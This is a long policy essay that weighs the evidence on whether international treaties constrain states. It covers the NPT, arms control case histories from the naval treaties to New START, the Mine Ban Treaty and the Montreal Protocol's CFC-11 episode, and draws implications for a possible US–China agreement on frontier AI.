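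Iran is the most serious current case. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has not let inspectors into the damaged ones since. Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that the IAEA has been unable to check Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from weapons grade. Inspectors should normally verify this stockpile every month. Before the strikes, it was about 440 kilograms, which the agency's head has said could be enough for up to ten bombs. The IAEA also does not know exactly where one of Iran's enrichment plants is.

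In November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that talks about inspections could not go ahead while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities. It also complained that Washington was offering up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and insisted that the IAEA keep what it learns confidential. This is the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman described. It also complicates the idea that treaties and pressure support each other, because the use of force has reduced what inspectors know. Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reports that lawmakers have submitted a bill to leave the NPT. The government, however, says it will resume full safeguards when conditions permit.

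The members' shared commitments have weakened too. In May 2026, a four-week conference to review the treaty ended without agreement, the third in a row to do so, with the United States and Iran in open dispute (WTOP News, *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement*, 2026). Negotiators had already cut a great deal from the text. The final draft no longer expressed concern about North Korea's weapons or called directly on Washington and Moscow to replace New START, the last treaty limiting their arsenals, which had expired that February (Geo News, *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*, 2026). The failure gave states without nuclear weapons another reason for their long-standing complaint that the nuclear powers neglect their promise to disarm.

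In South Korea, the American security guarantee is under strain. A Gallup Korea poll in July 2026 found that a record 61.1 percent of adults supported the country having its own nuclear weapons, up from 51.8 percent a year earlier (The Korea Times, *Less than 40 % of S. Koreans say unification with N. Korea necessary*, 2026). Meanwhile, President Trump ordered cuts to joint military exercises, and his administration floated a partial withdrawal of troops (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Nuclear-powered, not nuclear-armed*). The NPT's text did not change that year, so the rise fits the view that guarantees matter more than the treaty. But South Koreans' distrust of the North also rose sharply in the same poll, which could explain the rise too. South Korea is still in the treaty, and the institute that commissioned the poll warned against assuming that respondents had weighed the costs and diplomatic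 pressure a bomb would bring.

One country's decision could also affect its neighbours. *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons* (Dang, 2026) reports a survey suggesting that if either Japan or South Korea acquired the bomb, support for doing the same could rise quickly in the other. If so, each member benefits from the treaty partly because it restrains the others. Comparing members with non-members will not reveal this benefit, because a non-member also gains when its neighbour holds back.

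### What happens with other treaties

The NPT is one of more than 250,000 treaties. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviews the statistical research on treaties of every kind. Steven Hoffman, who led the ten-year project, writes in an article for Democracy Without Borders that the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's impact in numbers. They then combined the results of the better 82 in a meta-analysis, which puts separate estimates on a common scale and calculates an overall effect.

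Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security mostly did not, and some may have done harm. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* gives the example of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the analysis linked to a rise in child labour. Such results are hard to interpret, because a harmless treaty would look harmful if governments joined when a problem was getting worse, or started counting it properly only after they joined.

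Financial treaties may also be less effective than they appear, as von Stein's work on the IMF suggests. Trade and finance produce data every year for most countries, so researchers can detect effects there that they would miss when studying weapons. The 224 studies can cover only a tiny fraction of the world's treaties, presumably those with the best data.

Among the design features that negotiators could change, Hoffman and colleagues found that only enforcement seemed able to improve treaties outside trade and finance. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, therefore advise governments to consider including enforcement in treaties. The evidence is only suggestive, because negotiators do not add penalties at random and may be able to agree on them only where states already intend to comply.

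### Kept promises and shallow ones

The synthesis seems to contradict an older finding that states nearly always comply with their treaties. In the early 1990s, scholars including Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes reported that compliance was generally good even though enforcement was rare. They blamed most breaches on vague wording, a lack of means to comply, or social and economic changes beyond a government's control. They recommended settling disputes by discussion, giving struggling states technical and financial help, and making every state's conduct easier to see. They thought punishment was costly and likely to damage future cooperation.

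Both findings can be true if most treaties require little that states would not have done anyway. Downs and colleagues used a model of trade to explain why such treaties might be common. In the model, two countries each charge tariffs of 100 percent and could agree to lower them. If one cheats, the other punishes it by raising tariffs for a time. The threat of only two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent. With deeper cuts, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from complying, so the punishment has to last longer. Even the threat of never cooperating again cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

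A scholar who looked only at the shallow treaties in this model would see excellent compliance and almost no punishment, and might conclude that enforcement was unnecessary. To find out whether deeper treaties need more enforcement, Downs and colleagues looked at areas where the rules had become stricter over time. Under the old world trade agreement, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling, and the members authorised sanctions only once. When governments agreed to much larger cuts in trade barriers, they also set up the World Trade Organization, where a ruling stands unless every member votes to reject it, and the winner can retaliate if the loser does not comply. The European Union's members also strengthened their court as they integrated further.

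Downs and colleagues acknowledge exceptions. The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles abolished a whole class of weapons without any provision for enforcement. The Soviet Union's collapse makes the arms agreements of those years hard to judge, but a handful of such cases is enough to show that penalties written into a treaty are not always necessary when the political conditions are right.

The idea of depth also changes how to interpret the NPT estimate. The treaty requires almost nothing of a country with no interest in the bomb, but it required South Korea in 1975 to end a weapons programme. Fuhrmann and Lupu's figures average over both kinds of member, so the treaty could have had a large effect on a few states and none on the rest. Those few states matter most for nuclear weapons, and a few states probably matter most for frontier AI too, where only the United States and China are near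 the front.

More data will not help much with those few states, because there have never been many of them and each chose whether to join. Statisticians might still find a factor that led states to join for reasons unrelated to whether they wanted a bomb, which would be close to assigning membership at random, but nobody has found a convincing example. The existing studies do establish how strong the selection effect would have to be to explain the treaty's whole record. Learning whether it was that strong requires finding out what the governments that came closest to a bomb wanted, and why they stopped.

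## Case histories of weapons treaties

Governments hide much of what they want while a treaty is in force. Some of it comes out later, when archives open, officials defect, or the treaty lapses and others can see what its members build next. Case histories draw on this evidence and can explain how a limit worked on one weapon, which an average over many countries cannot do. However, their conclusions can depend on which cases the researcher chooses.

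### A survey of 44 attempts

In their CNAS study of arms control, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth collected attempts to restrain weapons, from the ban on poisoned arrows in ancient India's Laws of Manu to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Of the 44 entries in their summary table, they rate 29 as at least partly successful, six as failures, three as short-lived, and three as limits that collapsed once the world had more than two great powers. The results of the remaining three, all ancient, are unknown.

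The favorable score of 29 successes out of 44 depends on how success was defined and how cases were grouped. A limit counts as successful if states showed restraint in developing, stockpiling, deploying or using the weapon, with no estimate of what they would have done anyway. Five agreements between Washington and Moscow on missile and warhead numbers share a single entry, a success, while failed attempts to limit submarines take up two. The four treaties that created regional nuclear-free zones count under two headings.

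Five of the six failures date from before 1945, and 21 of the 25 later entries count as successes. Governments may have become better at writing treaties, but most of the older agreements were rules for fighting, which a war soon tested. Many of the later ones limit what states own in peacetime, or keep weapons out of places such as the moon, where nobody had put any. A treaty that no member has had a strong reason to break gets the same rating as one that has survived a hard test.

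Scharre and Lamberth explain the results by how desirable and how feasible a limit is. A limit is more desirable when the weapon seems more horrible and has less military value. A weapon may seem horrible because it causes needless suffering, kills civilians or makes war more likely. Feasibility depends on whether states can set a clear limit, comply with it and verify that others comply, and on how many states must agree. Military value matters most. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than poison gas, but states have banned gas and kept nuclear weapons because nothing else can replace them.

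The two world wars show why clear rules help restrain weapons. "No gas" was a simple rule, and commanders could keep gas in central stores where no junior officer could release it by mistake. Bombing was harder to restrain because both sides allowed it against military targets. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) recount in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that Germany and Britain at first avoided each other's cities in the Second World War. Then, in August 1940, German bombers hit central London by accident. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler then ordered the Blitz on British cities.

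A rule can also fail because it is too dangerous to obey. Maritime law required a submarine to surface, warn a merchant ship and see its crew to safety before sinking it. Germany tried to comply at the start of both world wars. But a surfaced submarine was easy to destroy and had no room for rescued sailors, and Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to attack. Germany gave up the rule both times. Russia had proposed banning submarines at the 1899 Hague conference, but many delegates thought they would only be useful for defending coasts, and the conference voted the idea down.

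These explanations are plausible, but Scharre and Lamberth drew them from the same cases they explain. It is easy to decide that a weapon had little military value once armies have given it up. For example, armies have mostly kept to an 1899 ban on bullets that expand inside the body, although police forces prefer these bullets because they stop a person more reliably. If expanding bullets had become common in war, a historian could have cited that advantage as the reason.

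### Battleships, 1922 to 1936

After the First World War, the main naval powers faced an expensive race to build battleships. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, they limited their total tonnage to a ratio of 5:5:3:1.75:1.75 for Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy. The limits covered battleships, battle cruisers and aircraft carriers. They also agreed to scrap dozens of ships, some of them half built, and to start almost no new battleships for ten years.

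Some of this saving would have come anyway. *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies* (Péczeli, 2024) points out that tight budgets in the United States, Britain and Japan had already begun to limit shipbuilding. Japan's navy was taking close to a third of the national budget. But even a government that wants to save money may find it hard to stop building ships while its rivals continue, so the treaty probably allowed deeper cuts than any of these governments would have made alone.

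Much of the competition moved to smaller ships. The treaty capped a cruiser at 10,000 tons but didn't cap the number of cruisers, so navies built many at that limit. The United States and Japan each turned two unfinished battleships or battle cruisers into aircraft carriers, as the treaty allowed, and carriers later mattered more than battleships in the Pacific war. Talks in 1927 failed to limit cruiser fleets, but a second treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited them along with destroyers and submarines.

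Many Japanese officers resented the ratio as an insult. In 1930 a nationalist shot Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi, who had accepted the London terms. Hamaguchi died of the wound the next year. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the limits ended on the last day of 1936. Britain, France and the United States agreed on new limits among themselves, with a clause that relaxed them if Japan stayed out, but war ended those limits as well.

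Péczeli also argues that Britain and the United States, which complied with the treaty, were weaker as a result when Japan began to compete in earnest. They had expected more agreements to follow, so they did not even build up to their limits. The treaty did not require this, and money was short during the Depression, so the treaty deserves only part of the blame. Still, a successful limit risks leaving the countries that comply less prepared for later competition.

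### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. It has more than 180 members but no inspectors. A state that suspects cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The treaty changed little for the United States, because President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, before the treaty existed. His advisers thought that a country with nuclear weapons had little need for germ weapons, which are hard to control, and that germ weapons would mostly help weaker states because they were cheap.

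The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up a network of laboratories called Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug company. Together with military sites, the programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments were suspicious but had little proof until a senior Biopreparat scientist defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992.

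In this case, the Soviet Union benefited from cheating for nearly two decades. It could hide its programme in buildings that resembled vaccine factories, and it faced no penalty while the work stayed secret. American restraint may even have made the programme more attractive, because the Soviet Union would have a weapon its main rival had given up. However, former Soviet scientists have said they assumed the Americans were cheating too. If Soviet leaders also believed this, inspections might have helped by showing that the American programme had ended.

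Scharre and Lamberth rate the Biological Weapons Convention as generally successful, with some exceptions. That is reasonable if one counts countries, because most members have no known weapons programme. But the rating looks far too generous if one considers the amount of weapons work, because a member country ran the largest biological weapons programme in history while bound by the treaty.

In the 1990s, governments tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats while exposing commercial and defence secrets, the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman described. The ban has still lasted. Most countries give up little by complying, because few armies want a weapon that can infect their own troops, and the ban builds on an ancient taboo against poison.

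### Nuclear tests, missiles and warheads

The United States and the Soviet Union began arms control by limiting nuclear tests. In 1963 they and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had discussed a complete ban, but the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year to investigate suspicious tremors, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. They could agree to ban tests above ground because other countries could detect such tests from far away, without inspectors. Testing continued underground, where the United States carried out about 700 more tests and the Soviet Union nearly 500.

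Radioactive fallout dropped sharply after the treaty, which was much of what the public had wanted, but weapons design continued. Chris McGuire, a former American arms control official, notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China* that the two sides signed only after they had run a huge number of tests and collected plenty of data. The treaty did rule out further explosions like the Soviet Union's 50-megaton test of 1961, which was too large to contain underground.

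Underground testing then stopped without a treaty in force. The Soviet Union held its last test in 1990 and the United States in 1992, and both began lasting moratoriums. A 1996 treaty forbids all nuclear tests, but it cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and the United States and China are among those that have not. In the 25 years after India and Pakistan tested in 1998, only North Korea tested a nuclear weapon.

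American laboratories replaced test explosions with supercomputer simulations and small experiments, so part of the work continued in another form. This probably helped the moratorium last. After about a thousand tests, the United States could maintain its weapons without further explosions, and it benefited if newcomers could not test either. In October 2025 President Trump said that the United States would resume testing on an equal basis with other countries. His energy secretary then said that these tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

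The SALT I agreement of 1972 froze the number of missile launchers the two superpowers could have but did not limit the warheads on each missile, with the results that Downs and colleagues described. The gap was deliberate. McGuire explains that the Soviet Union had more missiles while the United States led in fitting several warheads to each, so leaving warheads unlimited kept the two sides roughly even. Within a few years the Soviet Union was putting multiple warheads on its own, larger missiles, and Henry Kissinger, who had led the American side, said he wished he had thought harder about what would follow. The Soviet stockpile, including short-range weapons, grew from about 15,000 warheads in 1972 to about 40,000 in 1986.

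The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences. If one side could shoot down incoming missiles, the other would build more missiles, so both might be better off without defences. The treaty allowed each side two small sites, later reduced to one with 100 interceptors. The United States closed its site in 1976, months after it had started working. According to McGuire, American officials had concluded that the Soviet Union could always overwhelm a defence by building more missiles, which cost less than the defence. The treaty therefore restrained a technology that did not yet work well enough to be worth its price.

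The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished all US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union eliminated 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Missiles launched from ships and aircraft, where the United States was ahead, stayed legal. In 2007 Russia began to complain that the treaty did not bind China, and it later tested a missile that violated the treaty. The United States formally accused Russia of the violation in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019.

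New START, in force from 2011, was the last of these limits. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, about 30 percent below the previous limit, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Both countries kept more warheads in storage and had room for them on existing missiles, so they could reverse much of the cut fairly quickly. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine. It stopped sharing data and admitting inspectors but said it would still respect the numerical limits.

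New START's warhead limit mostly seems to have held after inspections stopped. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an American assessment that Russia may have gone slightly over the limit for parts of 2024, and the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* adds that the United States was highly confident there had been no large breach. A limit can therefore hold for a while without inspections. But neither side could be as sure of the other's compliance as before, and three years is a short test for forces that take decades to replace.

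In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year, without inspections. Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but his government did not reply, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. That left the United States and Russia without legally binding limits on their long-range nuclear forces for the first time since the early 1970s (*After New START*, 2026). Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) names the war in Ukraine and American worries about China's nuclear build-up as the main obstacles to keeping the treaty. In July, Russia's envoy to the United Nations in Geneva blamed Washington (Sputnik, *New START Treaty Not Extended*, 2026).

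An informal understanding may have filled the gap at first. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two governments talked. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, had warned the Senate that Russia could pull ahead in a race to load stored warheads onto missiles (Arms Control Association, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). In November the American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

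### Blinding lasers and land mines

In 1995 states agreed to ban laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. Many armies could have built them, but Scharre and Lamberth report that none has fielded one. The ban affected existing plans. The US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser that could damage eyes, and it cancelled the project in October 1995, the month states adopted the ban.

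The ban is narrow, which helps to explain its success. Soldiers may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy for a short time, so an army gets much of the military benefit without the injury. The ban also restricts lasers by purpose rather than power. A limit on power would have been out of date long ago, because engineers have since built much stronger lasers to shoot down drones, without breaking the treaty.

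Land mines were much harder to give up because armies everywhere used them. A 1980 agreement set rules for their use, such as fencing or marking minefields near towns, but many armies ignored it. By the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries, and they were killing thousands of civilians. Campaigners then pressed for a ban on anti-personnel mines, which go off when a person steps on them. In 1995 only 14 states supported a ban, and the forum where it was discussed required every member to agree. Canada invited willing states to negotiate outside that forum, and 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty in 1997.

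By 2022 the treaty had 164 members, and states had destroyed or given up more than 53 million mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined, so the ban did not cover the biggest armies, though the United States pledged in 2014 to use the banned mines only in Korea. Anti-vehicle mines remained legal, including those with devices that kill anyone who tries to remove them.

Scharre and Lamberth suspected in 2022 that many members of the Mine Ban Treaty had given up weapons they were not using anyway, and that Russia's invasion of Ukraine might make them reconsider. The invasion did lead five of them to leave. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. A country at war cannot leave the treaty until the war ends, so Ukraine announced instead that it was suspending the treaty, which the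 text does not provide for.

All six countries border Russia. Most of the other members have no hostile army on their borders, and they have stayed. The selection effect would predict this pattern, because the treaty held where countries gave up little by following it and weakened where mines had become useful. But the treaty did constrain Finland and Poland, which had each destroyed stocks of more than a million mines and now have to rebuild from nothing.

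### How limits end

| Limit | In force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1923–1936 | Japan gave two years' notice |
| ABM Treaty | 1972–2002 | The United States gave six months' notice |
| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | Russia broke it, then the United States gave six months' notice |
| New START | 2011–2026 | It expired, three years after Russia suspended it |
| Mine Ban Treaty | 1999– | Still in force, but five members left with six months' notice |
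| Biological Weapons Convention | 1975– | Still in force, though the Soviet Union broke it in secret |

When a treaty has an expiry date, governments must act to keep it rather than to end it. To leave the ABM Treaty, which had no expiry date, an American president had to announce the decision and defend it. New START expired, in effect, because Washington did not answer a letter. The two governments had used the treaty's only permitted extension in 2021, so keeping any limit required a new agreement at a time when they could agree on very little. Negotiators may still have good reasons to accept an expiry date, since a government that fears being trapped is more willing to sign a temporary treaty.

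A notice period gives the other members time to respond, like the response window in the game-theory models, but only if the departing state waits until it has left before breaking the limits. Japan gave long notice that it was leaving the naval treaty, and its rivals could anticipate the danger. The US Congress had already voted in March 1934 to build its navy up to the treaty limits. The Soviet Union gave no warning of its germ weapons programme, and nobody organised a response.

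A state's actions after leaving a treaty give a rough idea of what the treaty had been preventing. In 1937, after leaving the naval treaties, Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, when the treaty limit had been 35,000. The United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile about two weeks after the INF Treaty ended. These treaties had been restraining weapons that the two states wanted. The ABM Treaty's effect is less clear. By 2025 the United States had 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, fewer than the 100 the treaty had allowed, although it had put them in places the treaty ruled out. Trump's plan for a much larger shield, the Golden Dome, came more than twenty years after the withdrawal.

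This method exaggerates a treaty's effect if the same event both ends the limit and makes the weapon more attractive. Finland wants mines now because Russia invaded Ukraine, so its behaviour in 2026 is weak evidence of what it would have done in 2015 without the treaty.

Countries outside a treaty helped to end several of these limits. The United States left the ABM Treaty because of missiles in North Korea and Iran, both Russia and American strategists complained that the INF Treaty did not bind China, and China's build-up weakened the case for New START. Scharre and Lamberth think that Cold War limits worked largely because only two powers had to agree. But the collapse of one treaty doesn't have to end the others. The New Paradigms Forum's *Leveraging Strength into Peace* points out that Russia responded to the end of the ABM Treaty by abandoning START II, which was already moribund, but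 was still willing to sign a new treaty on strategic arms.

### Do strategic limits work only between equals?

In his Council on Foreign Relations article, McGuire argues from this history that two rivals have limited a strategically critical technology only when they were already about equal overall, or when one had decided that it could not win and should settle. By his account, no leading state has given up its overall lead by treaty, and no trailing state has accepted limits while it still hoped to catch up.

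Much of the record fits this pattern. SALT II, START and New START set equal limits on each side's missiles and bombers. The INF Treaty favoured the United States, and Mikhail Gorbachev accepted it after concluding that his country could not afford the arms race. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues similarly that START looked like a compromise between two ideas of a stable balance but followed Washington's. Today China rejects three-way talks with the United States and Russia on cuts. It has more than 600 warheads and they have more than 5,000 each, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). China has little reason to freeze that gap while it is closing it.

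The 1963 test ban fits the parity explanation less well, because the United States then had roughly 28,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union about 4,000. The treaty applied the same rule to both, but it let both keep developing weapons through underground tests. Perhaps unequal rivals can agree to a limit if it constrains them little.

The Washington Naval Treaty was not shallow, and it allowed Japan three tons for every five of Britain's or America's. McGuire's rule covers only agreements between two countries, so it does not strictly apply here, but this treaty is the best test of the rule's reasoning. Japan had asked for 3.5 tons, but American codebreakers were reading its telegrams and knew it would settle for less. Japan's chief delegate believed his country could not win a building race against American industry, which matches McGuire's exception for a side that has given up on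 winning.

Japan accepted overall inequality partly because the treaty gave it security close to home. The United States and Britain promised not to strengthen their bases in much of the western Pacific. They also had to spread their ships across several oceans, while Japan could keep its fleet near home. This left Japan at least their equal in the waters that mattered most to it.

Britain is the harder case for McGuire. It had been the leading naval power for more than a century, but in 1922 it accepted equality with the United States because the Americans could outbuild it if they chose. Britain gave up its lead to avoid losing it at greater expense. Péczeli concludes from the treaty that production capacity matters as well as the size of existing forces. Each government compares the treaty limit with the position it expects to hold after an arms race, which its current strength only partly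 predicts.

Stated this way, the rule is more convincing but harder to test. If two unequal countries sign a treaty, a defender of the rule can always say that the weaker side had lost hope or that some other advantage evened things out. Ruling this out would require evidence of what each government expected before the negotiations ended. Such evidence exists for the 1922 and 1987 treaties, but mostly not for current rivals.

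Unequal terms do not seem to make a limit end sooner, at least in this handful of cases. The INF Treaty, under which the Soviet Union destroyed more missiles than the United States, lasted 31 years, and the ABM Treaty, which set equal limits, lasted 30. The unequal naval limits lasted about as long as New START's equal ones, roughly 14 or 15 years. Resentment of the ratio helped to end the naval treaty, but the imbalance in missiles destroyed was not why Russia or the United States left the INF Treaty.

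The rule matters for AI because McGuire puts American companies six months to a year ahead of Chinese ones, and China still believes it can overtake them. He concludes that the United States should first convince China that it cannot catch up. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agrees that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently second, but he thinks the United States should be prepared to use threats to encourage a mutual deal. The naval treaty suggests that the weaker side might instead accept a lower limit in exchange for security where it feels most exposed.

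Advocates of building up weapons before negotiating often cite arms treaties that followed new spending. The Arms Control Association's *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization* gives their examples, including the ABM Treaty, which came after Congress funded an American missile defence, and the INF Treaty, which came after American missiles arrived in Europe. It objects that, by this argument, all weapons spending is necessary until there is an agreement. The examples also leave out build-ups that led to no treaty, or that led the other side to build more, as Soviet engineers did with multiple warheads.

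McGuire's rule has the same gap, because he studied only agreements that governments reached. The superpowers were roughly equal when they failed three times to limit anti-satellite weapons, so equality does not guarantee an agreement. Finding out whether equality helps at all would require counting how often equal and unequal rivals failed to agree or never tried, which nobody has done.

Research on the laws of war has come closer to solving this problem. As Lamberth and Scharre describe, the political scientist James Morrow examined 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, so he did not have to choose cases by whether the rules had held. He found that when one side broke a rule, the other almost always did too, and that one-sided restraint was rare. A comparable study of arms limits would be harder because it would have to include weapons that rivals could have limited but never discussed,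 and there is no obvious way to list those.

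## Case histories of civilian technologies: ozone chemicals, genetic engineering and human cloning

Limits on civilian technologies ought to be easier to keep than limits on weapons, because a country that gives up a weapon may lose a war, while one that gives up a civilian technology usually loses money, prestige or convenience. The cases where civilian limits held are therefore less reassuring, and the cases where they failed more worrying, for anyone hoping to restrain rivals who fear each other.

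### How the Montreal Protocol works

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable gases that manufacturers once put in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects people from the sun's ultraviolet rays. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol two years later, and every country has since joined.

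The first version required rich countries only to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. Members tightened the schedule twice in the next five years. Under the amended text of *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), rich countries had to cut consumption to 25 percent of its 1986 level by 1994 and to zero by 1996, except for uses that the members agreed were essential. Developing countries had until 2010.

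The Montreal Protocol bars its members from trading in CFCs with countries outside the treaty. This made production less likely to move to those countries, because a country that stayed out to make CFCs would have lost most of its customers. Joining therefore became more attractive as more countries joined.

Poorer countries also wanted money. The original text, UNEP's *The 1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), offered them only technical assistance. In 1990 the members added a fund, paid for by rich countries, to cover the cost of switching to other chemicals, and China and India joined soon after. The fund is now shrinking. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) puts its 2024–2026 budget at a record $965 million, and reports a campaign group's estimate that the next three years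 would need at least $1.23 billion. In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam’s emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026).

Manufacturers could sell substitutes for CFCs, first HCFCs, which do less damage to ozone, and then HFCs, which do none. DuPont, the largest producer, dropped its search for substitutes in the early 1980s, when strict rules looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when they looked likely. So the prospect of a limit helped to produce the substitutes that made the limit possible.

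HFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the members adopted the Kigali Amendment, which commits them to cutting HFC use by 80 percent by 2047. The original treaty had shifted part of the problem from the ozone layer to the climate, and the members took nearly thirty years to agree on a remedy.

The incentives were unusually favourable. AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* excerpts the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that the United States would have gained from complying with the Montreal Protocol even if no other country had. A country in that position has no temptation to cheat, so it isn't in a prisoner's dilemma. Sunstein contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which he thinks would have left the United States worse off even if everyone else had complied.

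Some of the reduction in CFC use would have come without the Montreal Protocol. The United States had already banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. The treaty probably made more difference in developing countries, which wanted cheap refrigerators and had less money for alternatives.

Members have now phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals the treaty controls. The ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs stay in the air for decades. WMO, the UN's weather agency, expects it to return to 1980 levels by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over the Antarctic (*Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). The weather made the 2026 ozone hole the largest in a decade, at 10.5 million square miles. A NASA scientist quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) said it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger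 with the pollution levels of 2000.

### The CFC-11 violation

The treaty's hardest test came after the phase-out was supposed to be over. CFC-11 is a gas used to make insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, and old foam leaks its gas slowly, so the amount in the air should have been falling faster and faster. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, May 2018) reported that since 2012 the amount had been falling only about half as fast as before. The paper estimated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, or 25 percent, although changes in high-altitude winds might explain up to half of the rise.

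They suspected new production. The difference in CFC-11 between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50 percent, so the source was probably in the north. At an observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 had begun to rise and fall with industrial gases from eastern Asia, which it had not done before 2012. Foam from demolished houses was an unlikely source because it would have required a sudden, improbable jump in leakage. That jump should also have appeared early in the United States, where emissions were falling.

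Hawaii was too far away to locate the source. Another team used stations on a South Korean island and a Japanese island that sometimes receive polluted air from China, and traced the air back with weather models. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, the researchers' own account, puts the increase from eastern China at around 7,000 tonnes a year, mostly from Shandong and Hebei provinces. That was at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* adds that campaigners and the New York Times had already reported that Chinese foam makers were using the gas.

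China stepped up inspections in 2018 and 2019, and emissions fell sharply. The figures below, in tonnes a year, come from *Factsheet for two papers* (2021) by NOAA, the American agency that runs one of the two monitoring networks.

| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56,000 | 7,200 |
| 2014–2018 (eastern China: 2014–2017) | 70,000 | 15,000 |
| 2019 | 52,000 | 5,000 |

Each world total could be wrong by about 10,000 tonnes, but the changes between periods are more certain. Emissions fell before the pandemic began, so the pandemic did not cause the decline. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, attribute the decline to stricter enforcement in China and elsewhere.

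That is the most likely explanation, but it has gaps. Chinese inspectors found far less illegal production than the air measurements implied. Production in eastern China may also have started to decline in 2017, before the scientists went public. Eastern China accounted for roughly 60 percent of the global fall, and nobody knows where the rest came from, because much of the world is too far from a monitoring station. Foam makers have also put somewhere between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of extra CFC-11 into new foam, which will leak for decades.

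The violators had about five years before anyone announced that something was wrong. That might have been long enough to win an arms race, but here the delay did limited harm. A few years of cheap foam gave nobody a lasting advantage, and NOAA expects the episode to add less than 2.5 percent to the ozone-destroying chlorine in the air. The monitoring also avoided the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman described, because scientists could measure the escaping gas from another country without entering a factory or learning military secrets.

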